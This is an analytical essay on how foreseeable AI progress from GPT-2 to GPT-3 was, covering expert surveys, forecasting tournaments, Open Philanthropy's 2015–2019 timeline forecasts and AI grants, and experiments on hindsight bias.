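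GPT-2 avoided some of these problems. It learned from ordinary web text, which was plentiful and didn't need to be labeled. People had designed the transformer, as Brooks would have expected, but OpenAI could enlarge it without redesigning it for each task. The cost objection was more serious. If chips improved more slowly, a company could still buy more of them, but its costs would rise faster.

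The essay was limited as a forecast. Sutton picked four fields where computation had won and did not count cases where it had failed. He gave no dates and did not discuss GPT-2. He has since expressed doubt about whether large language models fit his lesson at all, describing them in September 2025 as "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge" (quoted in Rogers, 2026). A funder who accepted the essay in 2019 had reason to expect large general models to win eventually, but could not tell from it whether that would take two years or twenty.

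### Could a reader have predicted GPT-3?

On LAMBADA, a reader who knew GPT-3's size could have come fairly close. From the smallest GPT-2 model to the largest, the error rate fell from 54.0% to 36.8% while the number of parameters grew 13-fold. If error follows a power law, the exponent is

ln(36.8 ÷ 54.0) ÷ ln(1,542 ÷ 117) ≈ −0.149.

GPT-3 had about 113 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Extending the line gives

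36.8% × 113^(−0.149) ≈ 18%,

or an accuracy of about 82%. Using only the two largest models gives 79%. GPT-3 scored 86.4%, although it had a few worked examples in its input, which probably helped.

The same approach fails on factual questions. The largest GPT-2 model answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly as the smallest. If the share of correct answers kept multiplying at that rate, GPT-3 would get about 87% right. If each tenfold increase in size instead added the same number of percentage points, it would get about 10%. GPT-3 scored 29.9%, and nothing in the GPT-2 paper showed which extrapolation to use or that the result would fall between them.

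The size of the next model was also uncertain, but a reader could have seen that a huge increase in training compute was affordable. OpenAI put GPT's training compute at 0.96 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero had used about 1,900 times as much the year before. Both figures were public by June 2018. A reader could not have predicted from published curves whether or when anyone would pay to train a language model on that scale, because that was a business decision.

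Readers of the GPT-2 paper had some reason to expect GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its input. The researchers had given GPT-2 example pairs to prompt translations and example questions to prompt short answers, but they did not measure how much the examples helped or whether larger models made better use of them. They also reported no arithmetic tests, so readers had no trend from which to predict GPT-3's three-digit sums.

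Some people published predictions about the general direction of progress before May 2020. In February 2019, OpenAI wrote of tasks such as translation and summarisation that "we can expect performance to increase further with more compute and data", and linked to others who had published similar hypotheses. *Implications of GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went much further, saying it would not be surprising if a future version could imitate AI safety researchers well enough to help solve AI safety. A sceptical reader replied that GPT-2 did not look like progress towards passing a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to seem human in conversation.

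Neither prediction included a model size, a date or a test score. OpenAI's was correct, but almost any improvement would have made it so. The forum post described something far beyond what GPT-3 could do. A funder who wanted a forecast precise enough to plan around would have had to commission one.

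## What did AI researchers and forecasters expect at the time?

Before 2019, a funder who wanted someone else's forecasts had to rely mainly on surveys of AI researchers. The typical respondent put human-level AI roughly 40 years away, but rewording the question could more than double that figure. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned precise forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people compete to forecast accurately. The tournament had 111 questions, covering periods from six months to more than six years (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

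### The 2012–13 poll

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll run between November 2012 and May 2013 and first reported in 2014. Müller and Bostrom asked about 550 people in four groups by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers from the 170 who replied were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

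Enthusiasts heavily influenced these figures. Seventy-two of the replies came from people at a conference on artificial general intelligence that the two philosophers had hosted. The best evidence came from the 100 most-cited living AI authors, of whom 29 replied. Their medians were 2024, 2050 and 2070, but their mean year for a 50% chance was 2072 because a few people chose very distant dates.

Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches would contribute most. Respondents could choose as many as they liked, and 48% chose cognitive science, 40% neural networks, 37% faster hardware and 36% large datasets. Most did not choose neural networks, even though AlexNet, which used one, had just won an image-recognition contest.

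### The 2016 survey and the wording of its questions

In May and June 2016, a few months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a team led by Katja Grace surveyed everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. Open Philanthropy was one of the survey's funders. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reports replies from 352 of the 1,634 researchers. Their combined answers gave machines a 10% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within nine years, and a 50% chance within 45.

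Some respondents were instead asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. That should happen no later than machines doing every task, but these respondents' combined forecast gave it a 50% chance within 122 years.

The team also asked for the probabilities in two ways. Half the respondents gave the number of years until an event had, say, a 50% chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the simple medians, which differ somewhat from the combined forecasts.

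| What machines can do | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 40 | 10% |
| The job of an AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| Every occupation | 90 | 0.01% |

The first two rows contradict each other, because a machine that can do every task can also do an AI researcher's job. In the last column, the answers to two questions that mean nearly the same thing differ by a factor of a thousand. Answers differed even for the same event. People who gave years put a 50% chance on machines doing every task within 40 years, while those who gave probabilities put that chance at only 30%.

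Researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected a 50% chance within 30 years, while those whose first degree was from North America expected it within 74 years. Seniority and citation counts did not predict the answers. More than half of the people asked thought their own view differed "not much" from the typical researcher's.

GPT-2 does not seem to have changed researchers' expectations much. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a follow-up survey from late 2019, in which researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Among people who had also answered in 2016, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to show reliably that doubt had grown. A funder who deferred to researchers at the end of 2019 would have planned for a date about 40 years away.

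### Why quick answers deserve little weight

The 2016 questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that it asked people to "just give us your current best guesses". A third of those asked said they had given little or very little thought to when such machines would arrive. Training a neural network does not by itself teach someone to forecast a field decades ahead. When people have no settled opinion, small changes in wording can change their answers a lot.

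In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) discounted the surveys mainly because he thought respondents had not broken the problem into parts that someone could investigate. He thought they might also have extrapolated from past progress without allowing for the money and people then entering the field. Enthusiasts might have been more likely to reply, which would make the forecast dates too early. Averaging would also hide the views of a small group working on the approach that eventually succeeded, because their answers counted no more than anyone else's.

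In the 2016 survey, some respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if hardware prices had fallen only fivefold instead of 20-fold. Their median answer was 50% less, the same loss that other respondents expected from halving the progress in algorithms. These researchers therefore already believed that cheap computation mattered a great deal, but the survey included no question about how much laboratories would spend on it.

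Short-range forecasts at first looked much better. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander graded the 2016 predictions for 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a good school essay. Of those he could score, six had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. Grace's team had repeated the questions in the summer of 2022. All nine milestones that Alexander counted as reached came earlier than the new forecasts, some of them before the survey began. For example, an AI had won at poker in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027.

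Alexander's explanation is that people choose a number of years that sounds right for how hard a task seems, and choose much the same number whenever someone asks. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical predicted date moved three years later between them. If he is right, the 2016 forecasts were accurate partly by luck. Their accuracy also depends on how one combines the answers. For example, Alexander counts the school essay forecast as exactly right for 2023, but Grace and colleagues published a forecast of 2026.

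The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In 2016, researchers thought AI would need about 34 years to match the best students in the Putnam competition and 43 to do publishable research. Nine years later, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### The record of false alarms

AI researchers had promised thinking machines before and failed to deliver them, which gave sceptics a reason to doubt early dates. Open Philanthropy asked Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, to find out what those failures implied. In a 2016 review of AI timelines, Muehlhauser wrote that "very little" was known about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. His own 70% interval for its arrival ran from 10 to 120 years.

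He considered the survey of the 100 most-cited authors the only one with a reasonably objective sample. The other common method was to estimate when computers would match the brain's processing power. He gave it very little weight, because estimates of the brain's power differed by many orders of magnitude and most AI scientists he knew expected software to be the bottleneck. He also noticed that when he changed someone's mind about one part of their argument, their predicted date rarely moved, so their stated reasons might not have been the basis for it.

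In a companion review of old forecasts in their original context, Muehlhauser found that hype about human-level AI had peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 13 to 30 years. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

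Other famous examples turned out to be doubtful. A 1970 article in *Life* quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Herbert Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years came from a passage that also said people would keep many jobs in which they had a comparative advantage. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, while 42% thought they would take more than 50.

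The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues against promising too much. There was therefore one clear false alarm about human-level AI, after which most specialists avoided such forecasts for decades.

That episode is a good reason to distrust inferences from skill at one game to general intelligence. Many early researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Someone who took AlphaGo as proof that general AI was close would have made a similar inference. Muehlhauser was also impressed by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would not lead to general intelligence. He thought Dreyfus had been largely right, and for roughly the right reasons,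 though AI researchers had barely responded to him.

But the false alarm is weak evidence about when AI will arrive, because 1960s forecasts of AI by the 1980s would have failed whether the true date is 2030 or 2130. Dreyfus's case also depended on the methods of his time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, shared some of his doubts, but suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns might require a different kind of computer, in which no single component had an easily described function. Deep learning fits that description fairly well, so objections to the older programs did not automatically apply to it.

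A funder also could not have turned this history into a reliable error rate. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at long-range forecasts in general and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to judge.

### Sceptics and believers on the record

Andrew Ng, who led AI research at Baidu, was the most quoted sceptic. He compared preventing AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars, and said the danger might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Karnofsky quoted these remarks in May 2016 and wrote that he could not find a systematic argument for Ng's view.

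In "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal", from January 2018, the psychologist Gary Marcus listed ten weaknesses of deep learning. He argued that it needed huge amounts of data, transferred poorly to new situations and could not reliably tell causes from correlations. He thought its progress might soon stall. He did not rule out general AI, but thought it would require combining deep learning with other methods. GPT-2 still made many of the mistakes he described, but a funder could not have learned from his paper how quickly larger models would stop making them.

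In a 2011 interview with the writer Alexander Kruel, published at the time, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put a 10% chance on human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His 50% date was 22 years earlier than the one the most-cited authors gave two years later. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told a conference in November 2018 that people should treat AGI in the near term as a serious possibility, but he did not give a probability.

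Some specialists had mixed views. In remarks from the 2012–13 poll, collected in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, the computer scientist Bart Selman called recent progress "both exciting and somewhat concerning". He thought large datasets and growing processing power were speeding up the field. Benjamin Kuipers, another senior researcher, still found AI research promising after 60 years but stressed the "unknown unknowns".

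By the end of 2018, a funder could find prominent, well-informed people who took early dates seriously and others who thought the question absurd. It had no good way to tell which group to trust. Legg and Sutskever helped run laboratories that benefited from excitement about AI, and Ng and Marcus had reputations at stake.

### What insiders believed in private

Dario Amodei has said that he wrote an internal memo in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", arguing that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic factors, mainly computing power, plenty of varied data, enough training time and a goal that keeps rewarding improvement. Sutton made a similar argument in "The Bitter Lesson" in 2019. Amodei has also recalled Sutskever telling him in OpenAI's early days that the models "just want to learn".

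Amodei offered these recollections after scaling had made both men famous. They show what he remembers believing but are weak evidence of how confident he was then. His published work at the time was more cautious. "AI and Compute" gave no date for human-level AI. Even a reader of the memo would also have needed an estimate of how much compute was enough.

Secrecy makes this kind of evidence harder to use, as with the confidential 2018 talk described in a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. If other insiders also kept short timelines to themselves, public statements made informed opinion look more sceptical than it was. But people can also claim later to have held a belief they never wrote down. The person who remembered the talk wished people would publish "hashes" of their private beliefs. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It does not reveal the text,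 but anyone who later sees the text can check that it matches.

Career choices are a more reliable record because they have dates and require people to give up other options. Matthews names several people who committed their working lives to AI, including Chris Olah, a pioneer in studying how neural networks work inside, and remembers thinking at the time that this was a bad bet. Their choices show that they took the possibility seriously, but not when they expected it to happen, since even a 10% chance of something enormous could justify the same decision. Matthews also had little reason to remember people whose career choices turned out badly.

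### "There's no fire alarm"

In October 2017 Yudkowsky argued that waiting for experts to agree would be a mistake. His essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" begins with a 1960s psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room while people filled in forms. People who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who ignored it. He wrote that a fire alarm tells people about a fire and also lets them know that everyone else knows, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

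He claimed that nothing would play this role for AI. Experts would keep seeing the difficulties in their own work until very late, and critics would explain why each impressive result did not count. Even inventors can badly misjudge how soon they will succeed. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, and the brothers flew two years later.

Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one said AI would not score 80 or 90% on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to. GPT-2 scored 70.7% on such a test in February 2019, and GPT-3 scored about 88% in 2020. The expert's caution was reasonable, but AI reached that range shortly after the two years ended.

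Grace replied in 2021 that the comparison with the smoke-filled room was misleading because people concerned about AI have years to discuss the evidence. She said discussion and research can lead groups to act on a danger without a single signal that convinces everyone at once. Her 2016 survey gives this some support. About 70% of respondents thought a well-known argument for AI risk pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and 48% wanted society to prioritize safety research more. A funder could have acted on that concern without waiting for researchers to agree on timelines.

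Later events partly supported both of them. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI, concluded that language models' progress in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. In the survey of October 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT's release, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. A dramatic event had changed many experts' minds, but the typical one still expected to wait more than 20 years.

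Yudkowsky's argument does not itself favour an early date, because one would see a lack of agreement among experts both five years and fifty years before general AI. If he is right, a funder cannot use experts' calm as an excuse, but still has to estimate the date from other evidence.

### A check from 2022

Forecasts made after GPT-3 can help show how much foresight we can fairly expect from someone in 2018. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Participants worked in teams and had incentives to be accurate and to explain their reasoning. By then, they could read the scaling-law papers and see what GPT-3 could do.

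Superforecasters gave a median forecast of $35 million for the computing cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, and experts gave $60 million, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. One team observed that costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Another pointed out that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, although the 2018 compute trend implied a cost of at least $200 million by 2021. Others expected training text to run short or technology companies to cut spending.

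Actual costs were several times higher. Tom's Hardware reports estimates of $170 million for Meta's flagship model of 2024, almost five times the superforecasters' median, and $107 million for xAI's Grok-2. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million of its 2024 computing budget on the final training runs of models it released, including GPT-4.5. OpenAI had probably already spent more than $35 million on GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022, more than two months before the tournament closed. The forecasters could not have known this, because OpenAI did not announce the model until March 2023.

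They also underestimated what the models would be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results for three language-model tests and the mathematics olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field 24.6%. Superforecasters put the chance of a gold medal at the olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. The same people expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology does not explain their underestimates of AI.

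Trained forecasters missed the rise in spending by a factor of five with two years to go, so it would be harsh to call a funder negligent for not foreseeing it in 2018. The forecasters had far better evidence than anyone had in 2018, but they saw that growth in the largest training runs had stalled and expected the stall to last. A careful reader in 2019 could easily have made the same mistake.

Their failure does not excuse every low forecast. AI specialists did better than superforecasters on the four AI questions, so knowledge of the field had some value. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that, across all resolved questions, individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. But a forecaster using that rule still has to choose a trend. In 2018, extending the most famous one, the growth in compute used for the largest training runs, would have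 led a forecaster to expect a model hundreds of times bigger than GPT-3.

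## What did the largest longtermist funder believe and do from 2015 to 2019?

Open Philanthropy forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, based mainly on Karnofsky's conversations with a few young researchers. It gave surveys and trend lines little weight. Karnofsky published the forecast in May 2016, and the funder does not appear to have published a new figure by the end of 2019. Over those years it recommended at least $97 million in AI grants, most of it to two organisations.

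### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy later grew. He took about eight years to accept AI risk as a serious cause. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written in 2016, he blames the delay mainly on how he interpreted experts' silence.

Karnofsky had assumed that any topic this important would have qualified experts. Few of them endorsed the arguments of Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), so he concluded that they must know of strong objections. In 2012 he published a long critique in which he guessed at the main objection. MIRI worried about "agents", programs that choose and carry out actions. He thought people were more likely to build "tools", which give people information and leave the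 decisions to them.

In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in machine learning. These people's colleagues mostly had no objection to MIRI's arguments, but were uninterested or worried about seeming unserious. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which had a message close to MIRI's. The book drew wide and often favourable attention, though Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. The critics he read did not use his argument about tools. After a conference on AI risk in early 2015, he decided that the strong hidden objections did not exist.

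Deep learning played a smaller part. It persuaded him that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might be unable to see why a program behaved as it did.

He hoped to recognise the next such cause faster. He accepted that other people had learned more than he had with similar time and effort, though he did not feel he had been stubborn or illogical. He was admitting to slowness in the years before 2015, when most of the evidence about compute and language models did not yet exist, so closer attention to deep learning would have done little to shorten the delay.

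### The August 2015 report

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) was a "shallow overview", meaning that staff stopped work on it after a fixed time. They knew of no single good source on recent progress in AI and relied mainly on conversations with researchers.

GiveWell thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. Early work might therefore be wasted, because other people could do it better once the dangers were clearer. But many surveyed researchers had given a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years, and a new research field might need many years to mature. GiveWell concluded that it was better to prepare, given this uncertainty and how much was at stake.

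Few people were doing so. MIRI had revenue of about $1.2 million in 2014, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had an annual budget of about $1 million. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research through another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, which received over 300 applications asking for nearly $100 million in total. Demand for money clearly far exceeded supply, though many of those proposals may have been weak. Open Philanthropy added money to Musk's programme that year.

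### The May 2016 argument

Karnofsky began his forecast by defining transformative AI more precisely. A system would probably qualify if it met any of three conditions:

- It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did.
- It could do, at a similar cost to human workers, the jobs that made up most full-time employment or more than half of all wages in 2016.
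- It was itself a technology, such as a surveillance system or weapon, that changed the world on that scale.

This is broader than human-level AI, since a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities, so its probability should be somewhat higher than the surveys' figures for machines that can do most human jobs.

He put the chance by 2036 at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would also yield at least 10%, and highly confident that it would yield at least 1%.

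The surveys and trends were consistent with this, but he did not think they could justify it on their own. Even among the most-cited AI authors, the mean answer for the year by which human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving was 2034, within his 20-year window. Computers might already have matched the brain's processing power, and if not, they had a reasonable chance of doing so within 20 years.

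Karnofsky's main argument started from two views of how AI would progress. The first was that each intellectual skill needs its own algorithm, so a program that reads scientific papers would be little help in building one that designs experiments. The second was that a few general methods can produce most skills, so a single breakthrough could bring progress in many fields at once. He thought that neither brain science nor AI research could settle which view was right. Most past progress had fitted the first view, but recent results gave some support to the second.

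Deep learning had brought large gains in several fields. In the leading image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. On a standard speech test, the error rate fell from about 24% to 8% between 2011 and 2015. One system had learned to play many Atari games at a human level without separate tuning for each. Karnofsky also cited AlphaGo, but noted that its hardware and funding made it debatable whether its success was surprising.

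The next step was to ask what remained to be invented. Karnofsky relied on Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three AI researchers early in their careers who were also his friends. Over several months they drew up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but that AI researchers had not managed to reproduce. Three other young researchers joined them. Karnofsky drew several conclusions from their discussions:

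- The number of problems was not clearly very large, though the group could have missed many.
- One solution might solve several problems, and improved versions of deep learning might solve many of them.
- No problem clearly required decades of trial and error, many major breakthroughs or a better understanding of the brain.
- The group's combined estimates pointed to at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

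He concluded that deep learning might be enough, perhaps with one to three further breakthroughs of similar scope. He called this a "live possibility", which is a much weaker claim than "likely".

Karnofsky also described what would have lowered his estimate. The most important findings would have been a longer and more varied list of open problems, or lower probabilities from his advisers. He would also have thought quite differently if the surveys had put the 10% date much later, or if computers had clearly been several decades from matching the brain's processing power. He did not list findings that would have raised his estimate.

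He compared this forecast with others to show that he did not give a 10% chance to every exciting idea. He gave at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years. Researchers could already name several difficult steps toward that goal, some of which would involve slow experiments and regulation.

### How much could a reader trust it?

An outsider could not check the most important part of the argument, because Karnofsky did not publish the list of open problems. He said that readers would need their own trusted technical advisers to reach his conclusions. The three researchers were friends of his who had chosen careers in AI, so they were probably more optimistic about its progress than most people. He had also discussed his conclusions confidentially with many other researchers and found few signs that the conclusions were unreasonable.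 This is some reassurance, but people may be reluctant to tell a potential funder that his forecast is foolish.

His method still had an advantage over the surveys. The group spent months on the problem, while survey respondents spent minutes, and it focused on the question that later mattered most, which was whether one general method could produce many abilities.

The larger weakness was that "at least 10%" sets only a minimum. If the chance were the same every year, a 10% chance over 20 years would mean waiting

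20 × ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.9 ≈ 132 years

for a 50% chance, which would come in the late 2140s. Karnofsky's own 50% date, by his later account, was about 2060. Both dates fit the published figure, so a reader could not tell from it what he thought most likely. He could also have doubled his own estimate later without making the published one wrong.

### What it anticipated and what it could not contain

Karnofsky anticipated that deep learning would spread to many more tasks. He also expected money to matter and quoted a prominent researcher's guess that companies had probably invested more in the previous five years than governments had since the 1950s.

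He paid less attention to scale. He measured the distance to transformative AI mainly in breakthroughs, but most of the later evidence was about how far existing methods could go with more data and compute. Some evidence of this kind was already available. He cited the 2015 Deep Speech 2 paper because its system had beaten people at transcribing some recordings. The same paper contained Amodei's learning curve for speech. No one could have used the curve to predict when transformative AI would arrive, but it was an early sign of Baidu's 2017 results. In early 2016, someone could also have measured how much training compute had grown from AlexNet to AlphaGo, two years before OpenAI published its estimate.

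The forecast predated the transformer, AlphaGo Zero, Baidu's 2017 results and GPT-2. Karnofsky had given unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from data that people have not labelled, as an example of a problem that might prove very difficult and slow progress dramatically. GPT-2 learned in this way and improved with size, so by February 2019 there was public evidence that the problem was becoming more tractable, which by his own reasoning was grounds for raising the estimate.

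### AI becomes a priority

The forecast mattered greatly to the funder's plans. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argued that the funder should make a bigger bet on AI in 2016 than on any other cause, more in senior staff time than in money. He saw few grants ready to make, and thought time spent learning about the field would lead to better ones.

He considered a 20-year window urgent for a philanthropist, because building organisations and research fields takes a long time. If he had seen no real chance of transformative AI by 2036, he would still have worked on the cause but given it lower priority. He also thought transformative AI could quite plausibly be more than 100 years away.

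Before committing, the funder sought out sceptics. It approached 35 AI researchers outside its circle and held 25 conversations. Karnofsky met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, though a few well-known researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. He worried that his advisers and the effective altruism movement might form an echo chamber, and that publicity about AI risk could lead to premature regulation.

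Daniel Dewey, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, took on the cause full time. The funder recommended over $100 million in grants in 2016, up from under $20 million the year before, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*.

### The main AI grants

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | Not stated here |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 | 5 years |
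| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | 3 years |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | 3 years |
| January 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55,000,000 | 5 years |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | 2 years |

OpenAI and the Georgetown centre received 87% of this money. The table leaves out other grants, including one to the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal.

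The Berkeley grant helped Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, start an academic centre for AI safety. Open Philanthropy wrote in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* that a centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to enter the field and help establish safety as a normal part of AI research. Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant provided about $1.1 million a year, and Open Philanthropy knew of no one else likely to give a substantial amount soon. It could have spent more on this project, which it already admired, though a new centre might have struggled to hire good people any faster.

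Open Philanthropy kept its first grant to MIRI small because it doubted the value of MIRI's research and found the quality hard to judge. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the later increase largely to a very positive review by an outstanding machine-learning researcher. Open Philanthropy had also supported other groups by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement. Neither reason involved a change in its AI timelines.

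Timelines mattered more in the case for funding OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy (2017) argued that AI risk would be disproportionately important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that in that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups working only on safety. OpenAI had first asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed a wider partnership, in which Karnofsky would join the board and oversee safety and governance work with another board member. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this role rather than the money.

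The grant page also disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers and advisers to the funder, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the funder's endorsement of OpenAI's approach to safety was worth more to OpenAI than the money. The grant was small compared with the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had already pledged.

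The partnership also gave the funder a chance to learn about OpenAI's research. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week, and OpenAI went on to build GPT and GPT-2. Amodei, one of the three advisers behind the 2016 forecast, has said that in 2017 he wrote his internal memo on the importance of compute. This doesn't show what he told Karnofsky, but few outsiders could have asked him more easily.

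The Georgetown grant paid for a new think tank led by Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, governments would probably face more demands to act if AI kept advancing quickly, and would need good advice. The funder acknowledged that the grant might come too early to produce useful advice, or might draw regulators' attention too soon.

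In September 2019, the funder recommended $19.5 million over three years for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a leading group working on pandemics (Good Ventures, *CHS — Biosecurity, Global Health Security, Global Catastrophic Risks (2019)*). That is $6.5 million a year, compared with $11 million a year for the Georgetown centre, so AI was a large commitment by the standards of catastrophic risks. Even with the Georgetown grant, the funder still gave less to AI each year than to either global health or scientific research.

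### Was there an update before 2020?

In the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) repeated the forecast of more than 10% by 2036 and said that short timelines "still look plausible". The forecast now played a larger role in choosing grants. Staff increasingly believed that they could make the most difference if AI arrived early, so they asked whether each project would be useful if general AI came within about 20 years. Dewey thought that supporting PhD students was among the best ways to prepare, even if AI arrived early, because these students already had many of the necessary skills.

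MIRI reported in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that its senior staff had come to think shorter timelines more likely, partly because AI research was attracting more excitement and money. In 2016, Karnofsky had already allowed for that growth, so it gave him less reason to change his own timelines.

In April 2019, two months after GPT-2, *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* (Karnofsky, 2019) still referred to a "nontrivial likelihood" of transformative AI by 2036. Karnofsky described this as a debatable belief that the funder should examine more closely, and hoped to have thorough reports on one or two such beliefs by 2020. The work proved harder than he expected. His *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* reported that the team had dropped its other questions about AI to focus on timelines, and had three unfinished drafts. The researchers had to learn several unfamiliar fields,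 and the funder found it very hard to hire for the work.

No revision of the 2016 probability published between 2017 and 2019 has been found. Coefficient Giving's list of key staff writings includes no timeline forecast between the 2016 post and Cotra's 2020 report. Staff may have changed their minds in private, but grantees and other donors had only the minimum published in 2016.

In the April 2019 review, Karnofsky wrote that the funder had decided for the time being to keep more money in reserve instead of expanding its budgets. He expected it to eventually devote large sums to the long-run future, but thought this area had fewer projects ready for funding than causes with nearer-term benefits. He also wanted more confidence in how to divide money between causes, and said it could be several years before total giving rose significantly.

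## How do hindsight and known outcomes distort the verdict?

Anyone who now judges Open Philanthropy's record from 2015 to 2019 already knows that language models succeeded. A fair reviewer tries to judge the record ex ante, using only what the funder knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. Experiments suggest that people are bad at this even when they try. They show hindsight bias, overstating how predictable an outcome was once they know it, and outcome bias, rating decisions made on the same information differently depending on how they turned out.

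### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) reports the experiments that started research on hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a description of about 150 words of an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence that gave the ending, but each group got a different one, so three of them read an ending that had never happened. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been, based on the description.

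| Ending | Average probability from students who read no ending | Average probability from students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The figures in the last column come from four separate groups and add up to 171%, though only one of the endings could have happened. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons with different events, endings and students, and the known ending seemed more probable every time. Its estimated probability rose by 10.8 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled the odds.

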